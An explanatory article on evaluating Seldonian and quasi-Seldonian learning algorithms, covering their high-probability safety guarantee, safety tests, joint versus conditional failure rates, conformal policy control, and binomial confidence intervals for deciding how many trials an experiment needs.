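# Evaluating Safe and Fair Learning Algorithms with Resampled Data and Simulated Episodes

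## Learning algorithms that guarantee behaviour and may return no solution

A machine learning algorithm takes in a dataset and produces a solution, such as model weights that predict who will repay a loan or a policy that sets insulin doses. Most algorithms look for the solution that scores best on a single objective, such as accuracy. Seldonian algorithms also limit the probability of returning a solution that behaves in a way the user has ruled out. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and sets the limit. If there is too little data to guarantee that limit, the algorithm returns no solution.

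In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the Seldonian framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, naming it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They objected that ordinary methods leave too much work to the user. A user who wants a fair model can add a penalty for unfairness to the objective, but must then decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to accuracy, and the right weight depends on facts about the data that the user rarely has. In a synthetic hiring problem that Thomas and colleagues built, a weight of about 4.9 held average discrimination to the desired level, but they could find that weight only by generating far more data than an employer would normally have. When the training set was small, even a well-chosen weight often gave models that discriminated too much. A Seldonian algorithm shifts this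 work to the algorithm's designer, and the user states a limit in units they understand.

### The guarantee

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the whole training dataset. The algorithm a is a function from datasets to solutions, so a(D) is the solution it returns given D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour. A positive value means that the solution behaves in the way the user ruled out, and zero or less means that it is safe. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of an unsafe solution. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm must return something safe with probability at least 95 per cent.

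The guarantee concerns the algorithm across all the datasets it might have received, because D is the only random quantity in the formula (any random numbers that the algorithm uses count as part of D). For a fixed solution θ, g(θ) is a fixed number, so a finished loan model either treats two groups acceptably or it does not. If someone collected a great many complete training sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ per cent of the resulting solutions would misbehave. With δ = 0.05, this does not mean that the particular model on a lender's computer has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

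Thomas and colleagues considered a tempting alternative, which is to restrict the algorithm to solutions that the data give high confidence in, one by one. This fails because an algorithm that looks through enough solutions will find some that look safe by luck. The chance of ending with an unsafe one can climb as high as δ times the number of solutions, so at δ = 0.05 a menu of twenty is enough to make the guarantee worthless. The framework therefore puts the constraint on the algorithm itself. The designer's task, which they call a Seldonian optimisation problem, is to

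maximise f(a) over the algorithms a in a set A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i from 1 to n,

where f measures how useful an algorithm is and each pair (gᵢ, δᵢ) is one behavioural constraint. The constraints hold separately, each with its own probability. A user who needs two of them to hold together with 95 per cent probability has to fold them into a single g. Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, and the label "Seldonian" does not require it: the algorithm has to satisfy the constraints while trying to do well on f.

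Seldonian algorithms guarantee behaviour only with high probability because, according to Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the same work, nobody can in general guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that controls expected risk instead. That method can modify an otherwise unsafe model until it is fit to deploy, whereas a Seldonian algorithm either certifies a solution or withholds it.

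A user might ask for something impossible, or ask for a very small δ with only a few hundred rows of data, so the framework allows an algorithm to return "No Solution Found" (NSF). It sets g(NSF) ≤ 0 so that NSF always counts as safe, which means that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian but useless. If a doctor already has a dosing rule, NSF means continuing to use that rule, but if someone must make a new decision and has no fallback, the framework may not apply. The guarantee covers only what the user specifies in g, so it doesn't protect against harms the user didn't think to include.

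### Candidate selection and the safety test

A small example helps with the mechanics. In 2023 Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, presented software for running these algorithms, and one of their sample constraints limits the gap between the shares of men and women who get a positive decision:

g(θ) = |PR(men) − PR(women)| − 0.15.

PR is the positive rate. Suppose a lender uses this constraint with δ = 0.05. A model that would approve 50 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants has g = 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so it is safe. At 50 and 30 per cent, g is 0.05 and the model is unsafe. These rates cover everyone the lender might ever assess, but the lender has only a sample.

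The usual algorithm starts by splitting that sample into candidate data and safety data. There is no standard rule for the proportions. Thomas and colleagues used 20 per cent of the rows as candidate data in their regression algorithms, while *Safety Test*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses 40 per cent and calls the choice arbitrary.

Candidate selection then uses the candidate data to pick the most accurate model among those it predicts will pass the safety test, because the most accurate model overall may well fail and leave the user with no solution. To make the prediction, the search computes the bound that the safety test will compute, using averages and spread from the candidate data but the sample size of the safety data. The prediction tends to be too optimistic, because the search tries many models on the same rows and favours those whose gap happens to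 look small there. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* doubles the margin of error during the search to counter this, and calls that a hack. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports that the same overfitting causes extra NSFs and suggests the same kind of remedy.

The safety test then applies the candidate to the safety data, which the search did not use, and computes a high-confidence upper bound on g. This bound falls below the true g with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns NSF.

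The guarantee depends on this last step. An unsafe candidate has g above zero, so it can pass only if the bound falls below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the search chose the candidate, provided it didn't use the safety data. A bad search makes the algorithm return a solution less often but doesn't make it less safe. The guarantee does require that the test be run only once. A user who keeps trying new candidates on the same safety data until one passes has the same problem as with the menu of twenty.

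Many other designs are possible, but this one is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split, test and NSF output when training language models on human preferences.

### Hoeffding bounds and t bounds

The upper bound can come from different statistical tools, and the choice determines how literally readers can take δ. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms estimate a difference between groups by pairing people, and the lender can do the same. It takes one man and one woman from the safety data, subtracts her decision from his (1 for yes, 0 for no), and repeats this with new pairs. Each result is −1, 0 or 1, and the average estimates the gap. Because the gap could run in either direction, the test bounds it on both sides and allots half of δ, or 0.025, to each.

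Let the safety data contain 1,000 such pairs, and let the candidate approve 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women in them. The estimated gap is 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

average + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of values, b is the width of the range they can fall in (here 2) and δ is the share spent on that side. The added margin comes to 0.086, so the bound on the gap is 0.186. This is above 0.15, and the algorithm returns NSF. Student's t gives

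average + (σ / √m) × t,

where σ is the standard deviation of the sample, about 0.70 here, and t is a percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.96. Now the margin is 0.043 and the bound is 0.143, so the algorithm returns the candidate. The lender gets a model or gets nothing from identical data, depending on the formula. To return a candidate with this estimated gap, the Hoeffding version would need nearly 3,000 pairs and the t version about 760.

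Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it holds for any independent values within a known range, whatever their distribution. The t bound is more precise because it uses the observed spread, but it is exact only if the sample average has a normal distribution. An average of −1s, 0s and 1s is never exactly normal, though averages of many independent values come close. The error is therefore usually small with 1,000 pairs, but it can be serious with very few. For example, a model that approves 16 per cent of men and no women is just unsafe. If it is tested on ten pairs, there is about a 17 per cent chance that it approves none of the ten men. The sample then shows no gap and no spread, so the t bound is zero and the model passes. This happens more than three times as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

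Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. They object to designers calling such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed averages, since the averages in real problems will not be normally distributed. They defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms because scientists, including medical researchers, routinely rely on t-tests, and because these algorithms can need far less data. In the synthetic hiring problem, the Hoeffding algorithm needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the t version needed roughly 10,000.

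That saving explains why much of the available code is quasi-Seldonian. The Seldonian Toolkit website has listed true Seldonian algorithms as a planned feature of its main library. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit's guarantees as provable, which is accurate when the guarantees use a Hoeffding bound but too strong when they use a t bound.

### Why test an algorithm that has a proof

In one run from the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C*, the algorithm fits a line to 1,000 synthetic points under two deliberately contrived constraints. On new data, the mean squared error of the predictions must be at least 1.25 and at most 2.0, each with δ = 0.1. The candidate passes, with upper bounds of about −0.24 and −0.27 on the two g functions, which place the error between roughly 1.49 and 1.73.

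This result is encouraging, but it covers only one line. We cannot tell from it whether another 1,000 points from the same source would have led to a line or to NSF, since an algorithm that succeeds on half of all datasets can produce the same printout as one that succeeds on nearly all of them. We also cannot tell how often the lines that pass are unsafe. In a real application, the user could not check even this line, because the true value of g is unknown. UMass Amherst's *Plotting* makes the same point about a first successful run and proposes running the algorithm many times to measure how much the constraints reduce performance, how much data the algorithm needs and how often it returns an unsafe solution.

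A true Seldonian algorithm has a proof that the probability of returning an unsafe solution is at most δ, but a program that implements it may contain mistakes. It might use a few rows of safety data in candidate selection, or put the wrong sample size into the bound, and still report that candidates had passed. Repeated trials can expose such a mistake if it pushes the rate of unsafe solutions above δ. That rate would not reveal a mistake that made the program too cautious, though unexpectedly frequent NSFs might.

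Trials matter more for a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, because no theorem guarantees that the bound δ holds for the data at hand. They directly test whether the approximation is good enough at a given sample size. They cannot replace a proof, because an experimenter can try only a few distributions, while Hoeffding's inequality covers every distribution within the stated range.

A proof that an algorithm meets its guarantee gives little indication of how much data the algorithm needs to return a solution, since one that always returns NSF also meets the guarantee. Some papers go further. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of returning a solution approaches one as the dataset grows without limit. A lender with 5,000 records cannot use that result to work out its chance of getting a model. The loss of accuracy is just as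 hard to predict, because it depends on how far the constraint conflicts with the objective in that particular problem.

Experimenters run the full algorithm repeatedly at several data sizes and record its performance, how often it returns a solution, and how often that solution is unsafe. This requires many datasets and a substitute for the ground truth to judge each solution against. Experimenters can sample from a synthetic distribution they define, or they can resample a single real dataset. Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* explains that the software resamples by drawing rows at random with replacement to make new datasets of the same size as the original. For algorithms that learn a policy for a sequence of decisions, experimenters run an existing policy in a simulator and use the recorded episodes as training data.

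## Performance, solution rate and failure rate

In pseudocode, with K trials at each data size, such an experiment runs as follows:

```
for each data size m:
    for each trial k = 1, ..., K:
        draw a dataset D of size m
        θ ← a(D)
        if θ is NSF:
            returned[m, k] ← 0
            unsafe[m, k] ← 0
        else:
            returned[m, k] ← 1
            performance[m, k] ← performance of θ on the ground truth
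            unsafe[m, k] ← 1 if g(θ) > 0 on the ground truth, otherwise 0
```

Researchers at UMass Amherst ran this loop on the line-fitting problem with error limits of 1.25 and 2.0. The data size started at 32 points and doubled until it reached 65,536, with 1,000 trials at each size. The researchers tested the returned lines on about 6.5 million newly generated points, a hundred times the largest training set. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* has a smaller experiment, which trains a model to classify 1,000 people as high or low credit risks. It uses 15 data sizes with 50 trials at each, for a total of 750 runs.

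In both experiments, the smaller datasets in a trial are the first rows of the larger ones. This makes the curves smoother, but neighbouring points on a curve also tend to rise and fall together, so five low points in a row are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

### Definitions and estimators

Let D be a random dataset of a fixed size. Suppose K trials produce R solutions, U of which are unsafe. The experimenter can then estimate four quantities.

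| Quantity | Definition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rate | Pr(a(D) ≠ NSF) | R / K |
| Joint failure rate | Pr(a(D) ≠ NSF and g(a(D)) > 0) | U / K |
| Conditional failure rate | Pr(g(a(D)) > 0, given that a(D) ≠ NSF) | U / R |
| Expected performance | E[q(a(D)), given that a(D) ≠ NSF] | average of q over the R solutions |

Here q is the experimenter's chosen measure of performance, which need not be the function that the algorithm optimised. For example, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* minimises log loss to train models that predict whether students will get high grades, then plots the models' accuracy. All four estimates have Monte Carlo error because K is finite. If no trial returns a solution, the conditional failure rate and the expected performance cannot be estimated, while the estimated joint failure rate is zero.

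Because NSF counts as safe, the joint failure rate is the same thing as Pr(g(a(D)) > 0), and this is what δ limits. The conditional failure rate has no such limit. It equals the joint rate divided by the solution rate, so all that the guarantee implies is

conditional failure rate ≤ δ / solution rate.

With δ = 0.05, the conditional failure rate can be at most 5 per cent if the algorithm always returns a solution, 10 per cent if it does so half the time, and 50 per cent if it does so one time in ten. If the solution rate falls to 5 per cent, the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits the conditional failure rate.

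### A valid guarantee with 40 per cent of solutions unsafe

Suppose an algorithm has δ = 0.05, a solution rate of 0.10 and a joint failure rate of 0.04. In 1,000 trials it returns about 100 solutions, of which about 40, or 40 per cent, are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires the joint failure rate, which is measured over all trials, to be no more than δ.

Unsafe solutions can make up a large part of what an algorithm returns even when the safety test works as intended. Suppose that candidate selection picks an unsafe candidate from 80 per cent of datasets, and that the test passes 5 per cent of these, the most it is allowed. The joint failure rate is then 0.04. Candidate selection picks a safe candidate from the other 20 per cent of datasets, but the test passes only 30 per cent of these because data are scarce, which adds 0.06 to the solution rate. The total solution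 rate is 0.10, so 40 per cent of the returned solutions are unsafe. The share is this high because most of the candidates were unsafe before the test, even though the test rejects 95 per cent of those.

In the extreme case, a user asks for something impossible. Every candidate is then unsafe, so every solution the algorithm returns is unsafe and the conditional failure rate is 100 per cent. The guarantee still holds as long as the algorithm returns NSF at least 95 per cent of the time.

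These cases are possible but not typical. In UMass Amherst's experiment, the failure curves never rose above 0.005, or five unsafe lines in 1,000 trials, while the permitted rate was 0.1. But five unsafe lines are about 0.6 per cent of the returned lines if the algorithm returned 800, and 10 per cent if it returned 50. The failure curve is therefore hard to interpret without the solution rate at the same data size. As the solution rate approaches one, the failure rate per trial and the failure rate per returned line converge, so the distinction matters most when data are scarce.

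### Which rate a regulator, a user and a designer need

If 1,000 lenders each ran this algorithm on their own records, about 100 of them would get a model, and about 40 of those models would be unsafe.

A regulator deciding whether to permit the algorithm can use the joint failure rate to predict how many unsafe models will be put into use, here 40 for every 1,000 runs. If the regulator instead inspects models already in use, the conditional rate is the share it should expect to be unsafe. The conditional rate also applies if lenders who got NSF keep collecting fresh datasets of the same size and rerunning the algorithm until it returns a model. Every lender then eventually has a model, and about 400 of the 1,000 models are unsafe. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to each run separately.

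A lender holding a returned model knows that the algorithm did not return NSF. The conditional rate is therefore more relevant to the lender than the joint rate, which also includes the runs that returned NSF. But the lender can't observe the conditional rate directly, and a rate measured in an experiment applies only if the experiment resembles the lender's own problem. The rate also averages over details the lender knows, such as whether the model passed the safety test narrowly or by a wide margin.

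The designer should compare the joint failure rate with δ, because the algorithm guarantees that this rate is at most δ, and should use the solution rate to judge whether the algorithm is useful. But a joint failure rate below δ is weak evidence that the safety test works. If candidate selection picks an unsafe candidate only 10 per cent of the time, a broken test that passes 40 per cent of unsafe candidates still gives a joint failure rate of 0.04. The designer can detect a broken test by evaluating g on the ground truth for every candidate, including the rejected ones, and calculating the share of unsafe candidates that passed. That share should also be at most δ.

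### Which failure rate the Seldonian Toolkit reports

Published experiments often report a "failure rate" without making the denominator clear. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial describes it in two ways. The outline of the experiment takes the trials that returned a solution and calculates the fraction of them that broke the constraint, which is the conditional rate. The notes on the finished plots count NSF as safe and include the trials that ended in NSF in the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure curve, which is the joint rate. Hoag and colleagues, presenting the same software, describe how often "the trained models" violate the constraint, which sounds like the conditional rate again.

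The library documentation cited here does not give the denominator of the failure rate. The Seldonian Toolkit's overview defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is unsafe despite having passed the safety test, which could describe either rate. According to the reference page for the plotting code, Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate plots.PlotGenerator*, the code labels the axis "Prob. of violation" and by default draws a dotted line at δ. That line makes sense as a limit only for the joint rate, which favours the joint reading.

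The ambiguity does not affect the loan experiment, where the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke the constraint, so its failure rate is zero under either definition. It would matter for an algorithm that returned few solutions, some of them unsafe. Users can calculate either rate for their own experiments because the library saves a file for every trial, with one flag for passing the safety test and another for failing on the ground truth. The joint rate is the number of trials with both flags set divided by the total number of trials, while the conditional rate divides that same number by the number of trials that passed the safety test.

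The loan tutorial also handles ordinary algorithms differently. A dataset of ten rows or fewer may contain only high-risk or only low-risk people, in which case logistic regression stops with an error. The tutorial counts this as returning no solution and excludes the trial from the failure rate, but it includes the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's NSF trials. At very small data sizes the failure rates therefore have different denominators, which favours the quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

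### Why average performance can mislead

A run that returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) has no accuracy to measure, so the usual performance curve averages only over runs that return a solution. In an experiment on house prices by Hoag and colleagues, for example, the Seldonian curve starts at about 1,000 data points because the algorithm found no solution with fewer. When the algorithm finds a solution for only some datasets, the average leaves out the others, which may be harder.

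Two algorithms, A and B, can learn identical models and still differ in average accuracy. For example, half of all datasets of a given size might be informative, producing models that are 80 per cent accurate, and half noisy, producing models that are 60 per cent accurate. If B always returns its model but A returns NSF on the noisy datasets, A's average accuracy is 80 per cent and B's is 70 per cent.

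Selection can also distort the curve of a single algorithm. Suppose that with more data A's models improve to 82 and 66 per cent accuracy, and that A now returns both kinds. Its average accuracy drops from 80 to 74 per cent, so the curve falls even though the algorithm improved on every kind of dataset.

One remedy is to compare A and B only on trials where both returned a solution, which is easy if the experimenter gave them the same datasets. Here the comparison would correctly show a tie, but only for informative datasets. Another remedy is to assign each NSF the performance of whatever the user would use instead. If the lender's existing rule is 65 per cent accurate, A averages 72.5 per cent over all trials and does better than B. If the existing rule is 55 per cent accurate, A averages 67.5 per cent and does worse. Whether A is the better choice therefore depends on the user's alternative,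 which the average over returned solutions leaves out.

In the insulin dosing experiment by Thomas and colleagues, the initial dosing policy was a natural fallback. They plotted one line for average performance over all 200 trials and another for the average over only the trials in which the algorithm changed the policy. The first line shows how much a patient should expect to gain from running the algorithm, and the second shows how much the algorithm improves treatment when it changes the policy.

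A performance curve can move because the solutions themselves change, as well as because of selection. In UMass Amherst's experiment, the returned lines had errors near the middle of the permitted range when data were scarce, and closer to the lower limit of 1.25 when data were plentiful. The objective favours low error, and with more data the algorithm can return a line closer to the limit while maintaining confidence that its error is not below it. The solution rate also rose with the amount of data before levelling off at around 80 per cent, so the points on the curve average over different shares of the trials.

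Performance averages also include unsafe solutions. In Hoag and colleagues' house-price experiment, ordinary linear regression had a lower error than the Seldonian model but broke the fairness constraint every time. The gap between their error curves measures how much the constraint increases error. It doesn't show that a user could have had a fair model with the lower error.

### Several constraints

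With n constraints, each solution has n values, g₁(θ) to gₙ(θ). The experimenter can estimate a joint failure rate for each constraint,

Fᵢ = Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) > 0),

and compare it with δᵢ. A user who needs all the constraints to hold will care more about the probability that a solution breaks at least one of them. This is at least as large as the largest Fᵢ, and by the union bound it is at most

F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.

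If 40 trials in 1,000 break one constraint and 40 break another, between 40 and 80 trials break at least one, depending on how many break both. In UMass Amherst's line-fitting problem, no trial can break both limits, because an error can't be below 1.25 and above 2.0 at once. The separate failure curves that UMass Amherst plotted for the two limits therefore add up to the rate of any failure.

The general Seldonian guarantee allows the rate of breaking at least one constraint to reach the sum of the δᵢ, but the usual design has a tighter limit. UMass Amherst's safety test returns a candidate only if it passes for every constraint. A candidate that breaks constraint i has at most a δᵢ chance of passing the test for that constraint, so it has at most that chance of passing the whole test. Whichever constraint the candidate breaks, the overall failure rate is therefore at most the largest δᵢ.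 With five constraints at δᵢ = 0.05, the union bound is 0.25, while this limit is 0.05 (approximately, if the test uses t bounds). Users of this design get that protection without combining the constraints into a single g.

Extra constraints can lower the solution rate. If a candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five parts of the test, its chance of passing all five is between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap.

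The Seldonian Toolkit's grade-prediction tutorial uses five definitions of fairness but, like Thomas and colleagues, imposes them one at a time in five separate experiments. Because each failure curve comes from a different set of models, the curves don't show how often a model trained to satisfy all five definitions would break one of them, or how much data it would take to get such a model.

An experimenter who imposes several constraints together should keep every g value. The Seldonian Toolkit's code computes one value per constraint for each solution, but the example trial file in the library's overview has a single failure flag, which doesn't show which constraint the solution violated. Separate failure rates help a designer find the constraint whose bound is unreliable. When a method's guarantee covers all the constraints jointly, the experimenter needs the rate at which solutions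 violate at least one of them. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), for instance, describe adopting a new policy only if it satisfies all the desired changes in outcomes with high probability.

### Testing a limit on average risk

A failure rate is suited to testing a guarantee about how often an algorithm returns something unsafe. *Conformal Policy Control* guarantees a limit on the average loss, so an experiment needs a different measure. The method starts with a policy the user knows to be safe and another optimised for reward, whose risk is unknown. It caps the probability the optimised policy gives each action at β times the probability the safe policy gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β leaves the optimised policy almost unchanged. The method starts with a low β and raises it as long as a cautious estimate of the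 loss, based on data from the safe policy and any policies deployed since, stays within the user's limit α.

Let L be the loss from the next action, which must lie between 0 and some maximum B. The guarantee is

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The expectation is over the random draw of the calibration data, the situation the policy faces and the action it takes. ε measures how unstable the choice of β is. It is roughly the largest expected change in β, relative to its size, when a different data point is left out of the calibration data. With a loss of 0 or 1, a limit α of 0.2 and an ε of 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24. The theorem assumes that the initial policy's expected loss is at most α, that all the policies involved allow the same actions, and that the search can always find an acceptable β.

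To compare this with a Seldonian guarantee, let r(D) be the true expected loss of the policy that an algorithm produces from data D, and set g to r(D) − α. A Seldonian algorithm keeps r(D) at or below α for at least a share 1 − δ of datasets. Conformal policy control keeps the average of r(D) at or near α. Neither guarantee implies the other. Take α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, with a loss of 0 or 1, and ignore ε:

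- If 80 per cent of datasets lead to a risk of 0.02 and 20 per cent to a risk of 0.40, the average is 0.096, which is within the limit. The failure rate is 20 per cent, four times what δ allows.
- If 96 per cent of datasets lead to a risk of exactly 0.10 and 4 per cent to a certain loss, the failure rate is within δ, but the average risk is 0.136.

*Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that its guarantee holds only on average. It cites Thomas and colleagues for stronger guarantees, but notes that these need further assumptions or more conservative bounds. One of its experiments, on filtering false claims out of medical answers, shows that conservative methods can discard more true claims. A companion method that controls expected risk kept at least as many true claims as its rivals, including one with a high-probability guarantee, and often kept many more.

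To test the limit on average loss, an experimenter draws new calibration data in each trial, lets the method choose β, runs the resulting policy and records the loss. The average over trials estimates E[L]. The theorem's limit includes a term in ε, so an average slightly above α does not contradict it. The experimenter therefore also needs to estimate ε, by removing calibration points and repeating the search for β. The trials also test the program, which approximates the calibration weights because the exact weights that the theorem assumes take too much computation. Trials of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a t bound likewise test whether a limit holds despite an approximation.

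This experiment is easier to run in one respect, because a single recorded loss per trial is enough for an unbiased estimate of E[L]. Averaging over trials also averages out the randomness of individual actions. Estimating a Seldonian failure rate requires knowing r(D) in every trial accurately enough to tell which side of α it falls on, which can take thousands of further actions for each policy. Conformal policy control also never returns NSF. It uses the safe policy when the data do not justify departing from it, so the average reward includes every trial rather than a selected subset.

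## How many trials are needed

In the Seldonian Toolkit's loan experiment, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm ran 50 times at each data size and never returned an unsafe model. The limit on the failure rate was δ = 0.05. An algorithm that failed on exactly 5 per cent of datasets would still have no failures in 50 trials about 8 per cent of the time, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. The result is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish that the failure rate is below δ.

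Running more trials reduces this kind of uncertainty, called Monte Carlo error. It does not correct errors that arise because the experimenter misjudges individual solutions or because the one real dataset behind the experiment is unrepresentative.

### Counting failures

Suppose that each trial draws its own dataset independently of the others and ends in an unsafe solution with probability p, the joint failure rate. The number of unsafe solutions U in K trials then has a binomial distribution:

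Pr(U = u) = C(K, u) × pᵘ × (1 − p)^(K − u),

where C(K, u) is the number of ways to choose u trials out of K. Independence can be hard to get with physical equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In a computer experiment it is nearly free, although a program that resets its random seed before every trial will produce K copies of one result.

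The estimate of p is p̂ = U / K, and its standard error is

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / K).

At the highest point of UMass Amherst's failure curves, 5 trials in 1,000 gave an unsafe line, so p̂ is 0.005 and the standard error is about 0.0022. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p̂, from about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

The formula gives misleading error bars when failures are rare, as they should be in a good safety test. If no trial fails, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the error bar has no width, as if the experiment had proved that the algorithm never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of language model tests in which a model gets every question right or every question wrong. With one, two or three failures in at least 14 trials, the interval has some width, but its lower end is a negative failure rate.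 Under a reporting checklist reproduced in *SREGym* (2026), authors should avoid such error bars. Bootstrapping the trial results doesn't help when no trial fails, because resampling fifty zeros gives fifty zeros.

The Seldonian Toolkit's grade-prediction tutorial uses 50 trials per data size, where Thomas and colleagues used 250, and says the only effect is to widen the uncertainty ranges. That is true for accuracy. But if no trial fails, the standard error of the failure rate is zero with either 50 or 250 trials, so standard error bars on a failure plot would not show that 50 trials leave more uncertainty.

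### The limit after zero failures

A clean record still rules out high failure rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of K trials without a failure is (1 − p)^K. We can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, every p that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^K = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

Taking logarithms gives K × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/K. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of more than 30 patients who had operations without complications.

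| Trials, all without failure | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An experimenter can also start from δ and solve for K. The limit falls below δ once (1 − δ)^K is less than 0.05, so

K > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is 28.4 for δ = 0.10, 58.4 for δ = 0.05 and 298.1 for δ = 0.01. The minimum numbers of failure-free trials are therefore 29, 59 and 299, and the loan experiment was nine trials short.

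Bayesian statisticians would describe the unknown rate with a prior distribution and update it with the trial results. After a clean record, the answer can depend a good deal on the prior, even when the prior is meant to be neutral. With 50 clean trials, a uniform prior gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 5.7 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near zero and gives a limit just under 4 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm passes only under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way, and recommends putting what is already known into the prior. That advice seems less attractive for these experiments, because most of what is known beforehand is the theory behind the algorithm, and the trials are there to check whether that theory holds for this program and this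 approximation.

### Intervals when some trials fail

The usual interval can still be unreliable after a failure or two has been observed. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.005, the interval contains it 94.5 per cent of the time with 591 trials but 79.2 per cent of the time with 592.

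One extra trial can do this because the number of failures is a whole number. With one failure, the upper end of the interval is just above the true rate of 0.005 at 591 trials and just below it at 592. About 15 per cent of such experiments have exactly one failure, and at 592 trials all of their intervals start to miss the true rate. Coverage climbs again as trials are added, then drops to 85.2 per cent at 954. Textbooks often advise using the interval only if K × p is at least 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that this doesn't fix the problem.

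Bowyer and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in their simulations, where nominal 95 per cent intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. But they drew the true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1, whereas failure rates cluster near zero. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of 100-trial experiments have no failures, and the usual interval contains the true rate only about 63 per cent of the time.

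The Clopper–Pearson interval, one of two better intervals in common use, extends the zero-failure argument to any count. Its one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the rate p at which U or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent. The two-sided version does the same at each end with 2.5 per cent. The interval guarantees at least the stated confidence level. The true level is often well above that, and Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user strictly needs the guarantee.

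The Wilson interval starts from the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each possible true rate p instead of at the estimate. It keeps every p that lies within z of those standard errors of p̂, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. Solving for the ends gives

(U + z²/2) / (K + z²) ± z√K / (K + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4K).

The centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the failure rate we would get by adding two failures and two safe trials to the record, so the interval has a sensible width even when U is zero. Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for small samples. Fairlearn, the fairness library that the loan tutorial uses for comparison, draws Wilson intervals with a function of a few lines in *Plotting Metrics with Errors*.

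For UMass Amherst's 5 failures in 1,000 trials, both intervals are about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. Both are far below that experiment's limit of 10 per cent, so the choice between them hardly matters.

The choice of interval matters more when the result is close to δ. A one-sided Wilson limit falls below 0.05 after 52 clean trials, but an algorithm with a true rate of 0.05 has a 6.9 per cent chance of producing 52 clean trials, which is more than the stated 5 per cent error. Brown and colleagues note that the skew of the binomial distribution reduces the accuracy of one-sided intervals more than that of two-sided ones. Wilson intervals are a good choice for error bars on a plot, but Clopper–Pearson is better for testing against δ, because the claim being tested is itself a strict limit on a probability.

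Under that stricter rule, each failure increases the number of trials needed. The upper limit stays below 0.05 with no failures in 59 trials, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181.

### Telling 6 per cent from 5 per cent

A quasi-Seldonian algorithm may miss its target by a little, because its bound is only approximate. Suppose its true joint failure rate is 0.06 and δ is 0.05. To detect this, the experimenter tests whether the rate exceeds 0.05, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the excess. The normal approximation is fine here because the counts are large:

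K = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.05)]² ≈ 3,100.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal distribution for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. A 90 per cent chance of catching the excess requires about 4,400 trials.

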